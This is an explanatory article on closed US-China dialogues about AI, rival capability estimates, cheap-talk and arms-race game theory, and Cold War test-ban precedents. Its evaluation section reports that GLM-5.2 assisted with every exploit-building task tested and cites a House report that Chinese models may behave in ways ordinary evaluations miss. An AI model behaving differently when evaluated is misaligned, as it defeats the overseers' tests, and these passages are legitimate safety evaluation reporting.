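# Confidential dialogues and technical exchanges on AI between rival states and developers

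## What these channels are and which errors they are meant to correct

Confidential dialogues and technical exchanges on AI are closed meetings, secret contacts and joint technical projects through which rival states, or rival companies, try to learn what the other side's AI systems can do and how it intends to use them. Contacts between the United States and China matter most, because companies in those two countries build most of the leading models. American and Soviet scientists met privately to discuss nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and much of the vocabulary for such contacts comes from the Cold War. As in that period, the basic difficulty is that neither side can independently verify most of what it hears.

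### The channels

Track one means official talks, in which delegations speak for their governments. American and Chinese officials held such talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track two means unofficial talks between private experts from rival countries, who often have access to their governments but cannot commit them. The dialogue on AI between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing is an example. In track 1.5, serving officials attend unofficial talks in a private capacity. In the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, which the University of California set up in 1993, diplomats and military officers join academics, and what the officials say does not commit their governments.

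William Davidson, a psychiatrist, and Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, coined "track one" for official diplomacy and "track two" for unofficial contacts in a 1981 *Foreign Policy* article called "Foreign Policy According to Freud". Their reasoning was largely psychological. Official diplomacy, they thought, comes with posturing and an underlying threat of force, and leaders cannot easily drop either because their own people expect it of them. Private citizens are freer to assume the best. They held that each track needs the other, so unofficial talks could not replace official ones. Their aim was to reduce fear and anger between peoples, which is much vaguer than correcting a particular false belief about a missile or an AI model.

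A back channel is a secret line that carries messages between governments, whoever the messenger is. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey if Moscow kept the promise secret. A technical exchange is a meeting or joint project in which specialists share methods, data or test results as well as views. In 1988, American and Soviet specialists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Contacts often move from one category to another. The Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as a Norwegian scholar's unofficial initiative and ended in 1993 with an agreement signed at the White House.

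"Closed" covers several degrees of secrecy. Under the Chatham House Rule, which the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London devised in 1927, participants may use what they hear, even in print, but may not reveal who said it or who attended. Some organisers go further and never name the participants, although they announce the meeting and publish a readout (a summary issued afterwards). Outsiders then cannot judge whether anyone in the room had expertise or influence. In the most secretive cases, the meeting itself is hidden. Hardly anyone knew that Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, had gone to Beijing in July 1971 until President Nixon announced it on television.

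Secrecy helps participants speak frankly, but it also makes it harder for them to pass on what they learned to the people who decide policy. A sceptical minister is less likely to believe a claim if the adviser making it cannot say where it came from.

### Errors about capability and errors about intention

Political scientists call a false belief about a rival's capabilities or intentions a misperception. Robert Jervis observed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that a state deciding how to act must predict how others will act, and that the image it forms of them and their intentions may be wrong. His later book describes how such errors can reinforce each other. In the "spiral model", as a review in The Cove, an Australian Army site, summarises it, one state builds up its forces, others take this as a sign that it is more aggressive than they had believed, and each side ends up overestimating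 the other's hostility.

Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) separates errors about capabilities from errors about intentions because they lead to war by different routes, including military overconfidence, arms races, pre-emptive strikes and failure to prepare. But errors about capabilities can also cause errors about intentions. Yarhi-Milo describes a family of theories which hold that states should infer an adversary's intentions partly from its armaments, especially from large changes in them. An observer who reasons this way and miscounts the weapons will also misjudge the adversary's intentions.

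Jervis's successors do not claim that correcting an error always makes things safer. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a state that is insecure without knowing it may refrain from a war it would start if it knew the truth, although misperception more often raises the risk of war. Similarly, a government that learned it was further behind in AI than it had thought might well speed up its development.

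Governments and companies repeatedly misjudge five things about each other's AI. Two of these, the size of a rival's lead and the strength of its unreleased models, are questions of capability. Whether the rival is racing at all is a question of intention. Safety practice and military use involve both, since an outsider needs to know what a developer or an army can do and what it chooses to do.

Published claims in the autumn of 2026 differed widely even on the size of the lead. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks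 of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### Is China racing?

"Racing" here means a national push to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, before the United States does. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute over whether China is racing as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer relies mainly on what changed after the Chinese company DeepSeek became prominent in early 2025: more policy signals, high-level meetings and new investment commitments. OpenAI has put the claim more strongly, describing China as "determined to overtake us by 2030". The Skeptic replies that President Xi Jinping has invoked, in the abstract, the kind of mobilisation that gave China its nuclear bomb and first satellite, but has never directed it at AGI. There is no sign of a state effort to centralise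 resources, and DeepSeek's success has mostly led to applications, including in air conditioners.

Several specialists side with the Skeptic. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy of long-term development. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Chan told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want to put AI to use. He allows exceptions in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, naming DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as men who do talk about AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese hopes of reaching AGI by having AI automate AI research, and adds that on current assessments China is not close.

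Much of the disagreement is therefore about who "China" refers to. The evidence favours the sceptics if it means the party leadership, but if it means the heads of a few companies, some of them probably are racing, or would like to be. There is also another kind of race. According to a joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Beijing deliberately promotes the worldwide spread of Chinese models to make other countries dependent on them. That could be true even if Beijing has no AGI programme.

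The sceptics' case rests on speeches, budgets and products, which would look much the same if a government had decided to race in secret. But a large secret programme would need many advanced chips, and Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, judges China to be far behind in those. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies used the race story to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Their interest in the story does not make it false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

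### What outsiders can learn without any exchange

Such evidence exists for capability because Chinese companies publish many of their best models as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this regularly and needs no permission from Beijing. To evaluate the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the parameters from a public website, ran them on its own servers and reproduced two of the developer's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

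CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the method. CAISI (2026) ran the model on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, covering cyber operations, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the scores it borrowed item response theory from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

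pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated the models' abilities from their results and put them on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take 28. GPT-5.5's odds of success are therefore about 14 times as high, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. To express this gap in time, CAISI looked for an American model with ability similar to DeepSeek V4 Pro's and found GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

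DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months rather than eight. The estimates differ because they are based on different tasks. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. It scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and 32% against 71% on a set of hard hacking challenges.

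CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which rules out one kind of cherry-picking. Even so, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap CAISI reported with an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has held fairly steady.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked at cyber skills alone. In July 2026 UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months that the institute had measured for models released between January and September 2025. It used two kinds of test:

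- Seventy short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched the best models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.
- A simulated attack on a corporate network, in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs GLM-5.2 got on average as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not itself been at the frontier.

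The headline range therefore somewhat overstates DeepSeek's capabilities. UK AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it comes from few simulations, none with active defenders. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models, so it may have slightly underrated them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached the same four-month figure for cyber using partly different tasks. This supports the estimate, but the two institutes work together, so their results are not fully independent.

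A lag in months shows which old American model a new Chinese one resembles, but not how long the Chinese developer will need to match today's best. UK AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that two closed American models made in April 2026. The next Chinese release, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, supported that caution. UK AISI and CAISI's joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and completed the whole network attack in one run out of ten. But on 41 tasks that involve turning a known software flaw into a working attack, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest American models did so on 20 tasks on average.

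Other test designs can reverse the ranking. In November 2026 an Israeli firm, A Security, had models look for flaws planted in web applications it had built for the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five Google, xAI and OpenAI models compared. The firm used its own four-agent attack system to run each model, and it did not test any Anthropic models. This does not contradict the government results, but people who want to believe that China has caught up can now cite this test.

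### What the tests leave for a dialogue to supply

Testers can examine only what a developer publishes. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, held back the parameters of that model's successor for two weeks because the new model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The delay is some evidence that Z.ai takes safety seriously. But outsiders could not find out by downloading anything what Z.ai's staff did in those two weeks, or what stronger models they may have been running.

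Published models reveal a little about safety practice. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack, and that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. These results do not show how a company decides whether to train or release a dangerous model, or whether anyone there has the authority to stop it. The House Homeland Security Committee says that the behaviour of Chinese models can also differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Its report includes an annex on the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Benchmarks cannot settle questions about military ties, because a bank and an army can use the same model parameters.

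Knowledge of this kind is also mostly one-sided. The leading American models are closed, so a Chinese institute can study them only through the access their developers allow, whereas CAISI and UK AISI tested American models with some safeguards switched off. Chinese officials have less evidence for judging the American lead, though they have at least as much reason to fear it.

A dialogue would have to supply the missing information about unreleased systems, internal safety rules, military uses and intentions. A rival has the most reason to mislead on these subjects. Most of what it says about them will be cheap talk, meaning statements that take no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check, unless it also sends a costly signal, meaning an act too burdensome for an insincere party to imitate.

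Better information may not be enough. Qian argues that American anxiety about China has persisted despite a year of evaluations that consistently put Chinese models behind. On a visit to Washington, she heard from several people that the United States should extend its lead so that it could slow down without falling behind. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

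## How talk that cannot be checked can change a rival's belief

Imagine two states, each deciding whether to race for a more powerful AI system or hold back. Neither can check what the other is doing. Each state is either a security seeker, which mainly fears being left behind, or an expansionist, which wants to get ahead. The table shows how much each type values each outcome.

| Outcome for the state | Security seeker | Expansionist |
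|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

A security seeker gets 4 if both sides restrain, 3 if only its rival restrains, 2 if both race, and 0 if it restrains alone. If p is the probability that its rival restrains, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. It should therefore restrain only if p is above 2/3. An expansionist always races, because racing gets it 5 instead of 4 if its rival restrains and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races.

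Suppose a security seeker starts from even odds that its rival is another security seeker who will restrain. That is below the two-thirds threshold for restraint, so it races. If the rival is also a security seeker and reasons the same way, both race, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it could have had. They race because each sees an even chance that the other is an expansionist, not because either is aggressive or careless.

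### What a reassurance does to the odds

Now the rival's delegates say in a closed meeting that their country is not racing. If both types would say this, the listener learns nothing and the odds stay even. If a security seeker would certainly say it and an expansionist would say it with probability q, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the rival is a security seeker:

(1/2) / (1/2 + q/2) = 1 / (1 + q).

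If expansionists would imitate the reassurance 80% of the time, hearing it raises the listener's belief that the speaker is not expansionist from 50% to only 56%, and the listener still races. At an imitation rate of 25%, belief rises to 80%, well above the 2/3 needed for the listener not to race. Belief is exactly 2/3 when the imitation rate, q, is 1/2.

The effect of a statement depends on how readily the listener thinks a liar would make it, so two officials can read the same transcript and rationally reach opposite conclusions. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that ignoring everything a speaker says is always a consistent policy. A speaker who will be ignored has no reason to be truthful and may as well talk at random, in which case the listener is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a "babbling equilibrium", where an equilibrium is a set of strategies that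 no player gains by abandoning alone. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to expect babbling when the two sides' interests match, but it is harder to dismiss between rivals.

With the payoffs in the table, an expansionist gets 2 if its rival races and 5 if it persuades the rival to restrain itself. Lying carries no penalty, so the expansionist always lies (q = 1), and cheap talk does not change the rival's belief.

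A costly signal could do better than talk, but it has to reduce an expansionist's payoff more than a security seeker's. The expansionist would give up as much as 3 to be believed (5 minus 2), whereas a security seeker facing a rival that would respond with restraint would give up no more than 2 (4 minus 2). An act that reduced both payoffs equally would therefore deter the security seeker first. Admitting foreign inspectors to a data centre might qualify, because a state with no hidden project would lose some secrets and some pride, while a state with a hidden project might lose the project.

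### Promises that suit the speaker either way

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann raised another difficulty, which applies even when neither side is an expansionist. In the security seeker's column, a state that has decided to race out of caution still gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races. It therefore wants the rival to believe its promise to restrain whether or not it means to keep it, so Aumann concluded that such a promise conveys no information.

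Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties that make a promise believable. A promise is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to keep it once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A security seeker's promise of restraint is self-committing, because a state that expects restraint in return does best by restraining itself, but it is not self-signalling, because the state would want its rival to believe the promise even if it planned to break it. Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that in practice people would trust the promise and keep it.

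Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this on students in Barcelona. Pairs of students chose between a safe move and a cooperative move. Each student earned 90 points if both cooperated and 70 if both played safe. If only one cooperated, the student who played safe earned 80 and the cooperator got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game. In some sessions, one student in each pair first sent the other a written slip stating his or her intended move. Each session lasted ten rounds, with new anonymous pairs in every round.

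In the mildest version, a player needed to be more than two-thirds confident that the other would cooperate, the same threshold as in the worked example. Both players cooperated 84% of the time with the slip and 21% without it. Across all three versions, the figures were 86% and 16%, so Aumann's conclusion was wrong as a description of how people behave.

Charness also ran two variations that matter for diplomacy. In the first, he changed the payoffs so that each player did better by defecting whatever the other did (a prisoner's dilemma). Senders still promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but both players cooperated in only 2% of cases. In the second, he kept the original kind of game, but senders chose their move before writing the slip, and receivers knew this. Mutual cooperation fell to 38%, which was not significantly different from the result without messages on his strictest statistical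 test. A delegation explaining a programme its government has already funded is in much the same position as those senders, so talks have a better chance if they are held before the funding decision.

One-way communication is also easier than a real exchange. Charness cites another experiment on Aumann's problem in which both players sent messages at once. They announced the cooperative move 81% of the time but played it only 42% of the time, though that was still better than the 19% without messages. Students playing for about ten dollars also have much less at stake than state negotiators, who must answer to a defence ministry.

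### A model in which cheap talk prevents an arms race

The worked example has only two types of state and assumes that half of all rivals are expansionists. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) replaces both assumptions. In its model, cheap talk can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

Two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets 0. A government that builds pays a cost c, which varies between governments and which only that government knows. If it builds alone, it also gains g from being ahead. An unarmed government with an armed rival loses d, which is larger than any possible c. Governments whose c is below g, the expansionists, will arm whatever their rival does. Baliga and Sjöström assume they are rare. All other governments would prefer that nobody armed, but would arm if they expected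 their rival to.

Without talk, even a few expansionists can be enough to make everyone arm. A government that puts the probability of its rival arming at p will arm if

c ≤ (1 − p)g + pd.

If the cost c is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with g = 0.05 and d = 1.2, then 5% of governments are sure to arm. Knowing this, every government with a cost below about 0.11 will arm in self-defence, raising the share to 11%. That makes it prudent for 17% to arm, then 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69%, 84% and finally all of them. No government has to make a mistake for this to happen. It happens whenever F(c) × d is at least c for every possible c, where F(c) is the share of governments with costs below c. This means there must be enough governments with low costs.

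Baliga and Sjöström then let each government announce "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding whether to arm. They prove that the obvious code, in which aggressive governments say Hawk and peaceful ones say Dove, leads to an arms race with certainty. Hearing Hawk makes the other side arm, so an aggressive government would rather say Dove. A less intuitive code does work.

| Type of government | Cost of arming | Says | Then |
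|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Lowest | Dove | Arms |
| Fairly tough | Middling | Hawk | Restrains if the rival also said Hawk, otherwise arms |
| Normal | Highest | Dove | Restrains if the rival also said Dove, otherwise arms |

Very tough governments say Dove because they want the rival to stay unarmed while they build. Normal governments say it because they want peace and are willing to risk being cheated. Fairly tough governments care most about matching the rival, so they say Hawk, giving up some chance of a peaceful rival in exchange for certainty about what will happen next. Two governments that both say Hawk can safely refrain from arming, because a very tough government would have said Dove. And because the fairly tough governments have identified themselves, fewer of the governments that say Dove would arm at the slightest doubt, so the contagion stops.

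The chance of an arms race approaches zero as expansionists become very rare, but it falls slowly. Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations with the same illustrative numbers gives a 43% chance that both sides restrain when 5% of governments are expansionists, 63% when 1% are, and 85% when 0.1% are. In the 5% case, there is also a 27% chance that a peaceful government restrains while its rival arms. Baliga and Sjöström show that no cheap talk can remove this danger. Any equilibrium that sometimes avoids a race must sometimes let an expansionist arm against a peaceful rival, because an expansionist will never reveal itself. Their historical example is the naval agreement of 1935, in which Hitler accepted a fleet 35% the size of Britain's without intending to keep to that limit.

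The result also depends on g being small. If getting ahead is worth a great deal, most governments have a reason to arm whatever the rival does, and talk accomplishes no more than it did in Charness's prisoner's dilemma. Someone who believes that the first state to reach AGI will dominate the others is assuming a large g, which implies that closed dialogues can do little about the race itself. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy is assuming a small g and will therefore see more value in dialogue, even if both agree completely about how honest the Chinese or American delegates are.

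Hostile statements can be informative too. In Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), a threatened state can find new allies, build arms or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. An adversary's words alone can then change what others believe about its intentions. This makes sense partly because a threat that takes no effort to make may still provoke a damaging reaction, which gives a state some reason not to make threats idly.

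### What makes a false reassurance harder to sustain

The expansionist in the worked example faced no penalty for lying, but in practice a liar may be caught. Suppose the listener detects a lie with probability x, in which case it races anyway and the liar suffers a further penalty P. The expansionist gains 3 if the lie succeeds, so it expects to gain from lying only if 3(1 − x) > xP. A penalty above 3 is enough to deter lying if the chance of detection is one in two, but the penalty has to be above 9 if the chance is one in four. Several features of expert exchanges can raise the probability of detection or the penalty.

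Repeated meetings give a liar more chances to slip. Suppose an expansionist has an 80% chance of getting through any one meeting without giving itself away, while a security seeker always gets through. After three meetings, an expansionist has a 51% chance of still being undetected, and a listener who has seen no slip is 66% confident that the other side is a security seeker, just short of the threshold for restraint. After a fourth, the chance of being undetected falls to 41%, the listener's confidence rises to 71%, and the listener restrains. Aumann and Hart (2003) prove more generally in *Long Cheap Talk* that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information.

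The arithmetic assumes that each meeting is an independent test. If an expansionist government has prepared a cover story and briefed everyone on it, and it goes undetected in the first meeting, it will probably go undetected in the tenth. Soviet officials maintained a false account of the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak for years, including in front of foreign experts. Regular meetings can even help a liar, who can tell the truth about small matters to be believed about a large one.

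Lying in technical detail takes more work than lying in general terms. A developer can say "We take safety seriously" whatever the facts are, but an account of how it tested a model, including what failed, has to be consistent with the number of chips involved, the time the tests took and what is known about similar models. Another engineer can also ask questions that the speaker did not prepare for. But this works only if the speaker knows enough to answer. A scientist who has been kept away from the military programme can sincerely deny that it exists, and an expert questioner will find nothing wrong with the answer.

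The listener can also compare what it hears with intelligence and public evidence. Satellite images and chip purchases give it some idea of a programme's size, and CAISI and UK AISI's tests of open-weight models give it some idea of quality. Because the speaker does not know exactly what the listener has seen, it may avoid even lies that the listener would not have caught. Such comparisons help least with intentions, on which there may be no evidence.

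Reputation raises the penalty for lying. Governments deal with each other on many subjects, so a lie about one can damage trust on the others, and an expert caught lying may not be invited back. But losing the invitation hurts the expert, while the government benefits from the lie. A state that thinks it is about to win a decisive technology also has little reason to worry about whether others will trust it next year.

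Claims about capability are slightly different because a speaker may want to exaggerate only a little. Farrell and Rabin explain a result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel: if a developer always wants others to think its models are somewhat better than they are, precise claims become useless. Listeners would discount them, and the developer would inflate them further to compensate. Vague claims can still be believed. If the only believable statements are "roughly level with you" and "well behind you", a developer that is well behind may admit it, because claiming to be level would provoke a reaction meant for a much stronger rival. The more a developer wants to exaggerate, the vaguer its claims must be. A closed meeting is thus more likely to correct a two-year error in a rival's estimate than a two-month error.

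A government can apply the right discount to what a rival says only if it knows which way the rival wants to mislead. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union wanted to seem stronger than it was, whereas the expansionist in the worked example wants to seem less ambitious than it is.

### Privacy and lying

Public statements reach audiences at home as well as foreign rivals. An official who says publicly that the country's models are a year behind, or that its leaders fear losing control of the technology, may be punished at home. Sincere and insincere governments therefore tend to sound alike in public, and a rival learns little from listening to them. Privacy removes the domestic penalty, as it did for Robert Kennedy's offer on the missiles in Turkey.

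But privacy also lowers the penalty for lying. Fewer people hear the false statement, so fewer can notice the lie, and the victim may be unable to complain without revealing that the meeting took place. The speaker can also tell different delegations different things. In the terms used above, both x and P fall.

Which effect is larger probably depends on what the speaker says. A reassurance that the government also gives in public gains nothing from being given privately, and it is easier to fake than an admission that would embarrass the speaker if it leaked. Such an admission gives the listener something to use against the speaker, which brings it closer to a costly signal. By this reasoning, a listener in a closed meeting should give most weight to admissions against the speaker's interest, such as a failed safety test or a disagreement within the government, and least to general assurances.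 But an intelligence service that understands this can invent an embarrassing admission.

Baliga and Sjöström's result does not settle the matter, because their model has only two players and no outside audience. Farrell and Rabin observe that communication often fails because each party thinks it should keep a secret, but would think otherwise if it knew what the other knew. A mediator can sometimes help by collecting information from both and passing on only part of it, depending on what the other side has disclosed. This supports using a trusted convener, which is different from supporting secrecy.

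### When accurate knowledge makes a race more dangerous

A listener that comes to believe the truth may not act more safely. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled competing AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found that developers' knowledge of each other's capabilities can increase the danger.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a more general model that includes the earlier one as a special case. Two states with different research capabilities each choose a safety level from 0 to 1, and every unit of safety reduces a state's performance in the race by one unit. The winner then deploys the technology. If its safety level is 0.7, deployment succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states equally. A state receives 1 for winning and deploying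 successfully, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins and deploys successfully, where η stands for enmity. When η is 1, a state dislikes its rival's success as much as a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that the better performer always wins. If both sides also know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 or more chooses complete safety. With a lead of 0.45, it chooses 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With a lead of 0.09, the risk is 90%. When states know only their own capability, a strong state assumes that it is probably ahead and takes more care, even if a rival is right behind it. Telling two strong rivals how close they are removes this extra care.

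Emery-Xu and colleagues include luck in their model. They set the odds that one state wins at e^(m × its performance lead), where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. In one set of simulations, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and η at 0.9, public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge when m was above about 6, and safer below that. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

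Disclosure has opposite effects depending on how close the rivals turn out to be. States that discover they are far apart can relax, because the laggard sees that cutting corners is futile, while those that discover they are close cut more corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the calming effect to be stronger early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and the corner-cutting effect to be stronger near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942, the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb and had turned to secrecy and speed.

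Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure could have prevented the missile race, their main example of where disclosure might have helped. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the US government learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the paper's own figures make the suggestion doubtful, because the American total passed 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after the error had been corrected. Emery-Xu and colleagues report something similar about the first atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one, yet the Manhattan Project continued to take unnecessary risks after Germany's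 defeat was in sight. A programme can continue after the belief that justified it has gone, because it has acquired a budget and supporters.

The model assumes that "public" information is true, so it excludes lying, and it also leaves out bargaining between states. Lower enmity never reduces safety in any of its information scenarios, and often increases it. A dialogue that makes two governments less afraid of each other's success may therefore do good even if neither learns anything about the other's AI models, though it could do harm if they learn only that they are four months apart.

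*The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, analyses a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a bargain can sometimes enforce itself, because each side loses something if it collapses. When technological pre-eminence is very valuable, though, whether rivals can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them. To tell whether a deal was possible, they would need a reasonably accurate idea of that gap, even though this information might provoke a race.

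Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified another danger of openness in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). To reassure a rival that it is keeping an agreement, a state has to reveal a good deal, and what it reveals may also help the rival to attack. They argue that this problem has undermined arms control in several periods, including the Cold War and the inspections of Iraq after 1991. In AI, the equivalent fear would be that a visitor who learns enough to confirm what a developer is training also learns how to copy it, steal it or sabotage the data centre. Security seekers therefore also have reasons to refuse to share details, so a refusal is weak evidence of bad intentions.

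### From the meeting to the ministry

In a closed dialogue, the people who hear a reassurance are rarely the people who decide, so it must convince the participants, who must then convince the decision-makers. Specialists in unofficial diplomacy call this second step transfer. Game theorists usually leave it out because they treat a state as a single decision-maker.

*Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) provides some measured evidence on the first step. It compared participants in an intensive four-day workshop in Sri Lanka, then divided by a long ethnic conflict, with two control groups. The participants had greater empathy for members of the other ethnic group. The control groups make this much stronger evidence than the usual reports from participants that they found a meeting useful.

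Any such study has a selection problem, because organisers invite people who seem suitable, and those who accept are likely to be more open to the other side than those who decline. A fair comparison needs people who were equally willing to attend but did not, ideally because a lottery excluded them. Measuring empathy is also not enough, since someone can feel more warmly towards a rival while being just as wrong about its missiles or its AI models. Researchers testing AI dialogues would ask participants factual questions before and after, such as how many months separate two countries' best systems or who has the authority to stop a training run, and would later compare the answers with the facts. Even when attitudes do change, a few participants may have little effect on events. Sri Lanka's government and the Tamil Tigers returned to full-scale war in 2006, which one four-day workshop could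 hardly have prevented.

The formula for belief partly explains this. Suppose a participant thinks that an insincere rival would seem sincere 30% of the time. After a meeting in which the rival seems sincere, her belief that the rival is a security seeker rises from 50% to 77%, and she favours restraint. Her minister has the same information about the rival and accepts the 30% figure, but he is less sure of her judgement. He suspects that people who attend such meetings tend to be charmed, and that even when a rival fails to seem sincere, there is a 40% chance that they will come home reassured. He therefore puts the chance of a favourable report about an expansionist at 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%. His belief rises to only 63%, and he continues to race.

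Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist, ran unofficial workshops for Israelis and Palestinians over several decades. He wanted participants to build a working relationship across the conflict but thought it should stay uneasy, because people who grew too close to the other side would lose their credibility at home. A workshop that succeeds completely with its participants may therefore fail to influence people outside it.

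The choice of participants involves a related compromise. Peter Jones, a former Canadian official who has organised and written about unofficial talks, stresses the importance of participants who can reach decision-makers. Those closest to government can deliver a message to the right person, but they are the most likely to repeat their government's position and the least free to admit doubts about it. Independent academics can speak more openly, but officials can more easily ignore them. Dalia Dassa Kaye, who studied unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia, found that the talks changed participating elites' thinking more than they directly changed policy. She saw influence on policy as a long process in which ideas have to win wider support at home before governments act on them.

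Such support is not guaranteed, because some people at home prefer the race. Baliga and Sjöström note that their model leaves out extremists, who may lose from reduced tension and can provoke the other side to restore it. In AI, the opposition could come from anyone whose budget, contract or career depends on the rival being a threat. A returning participant who reports that the rival is less dangerous than everyone believed is asking these people to accept a loss based on a conversation they did not hear.

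## American and Soviet scientists and the nuclear test ban, 1957-1988

For thirty years American and Soviet scientists argued about whether a country could test a nuclear weapon underground without being detected. The argument began in earnest after 19 September 1957, when the United States set off Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion whose radioactive products all stayed in the rock. It had a yield of 1.7 kilotons, the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT. Aircraft can collect debris from an explosion in the air, but a deep explosion sends out only seismic waves, which look much like those of a small earthquake. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would sign a test ban and keep testing underground. Reliable instruments would have eased that fear, as well as Soviet officials' fear that the inspectors Washington wanted to send would be spies.

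### Pugwash

Two months before Rainier, 22 scientists, seven of them American and three Soviet, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The physicist Joseph Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had launched the initiative. It grew into a regular series, the Pugwash Conferences, which became the best-known example of track two in the Cold War. Participants attended as private individuals. The organisers excluded journalists and usually published only a short statement afterwards.

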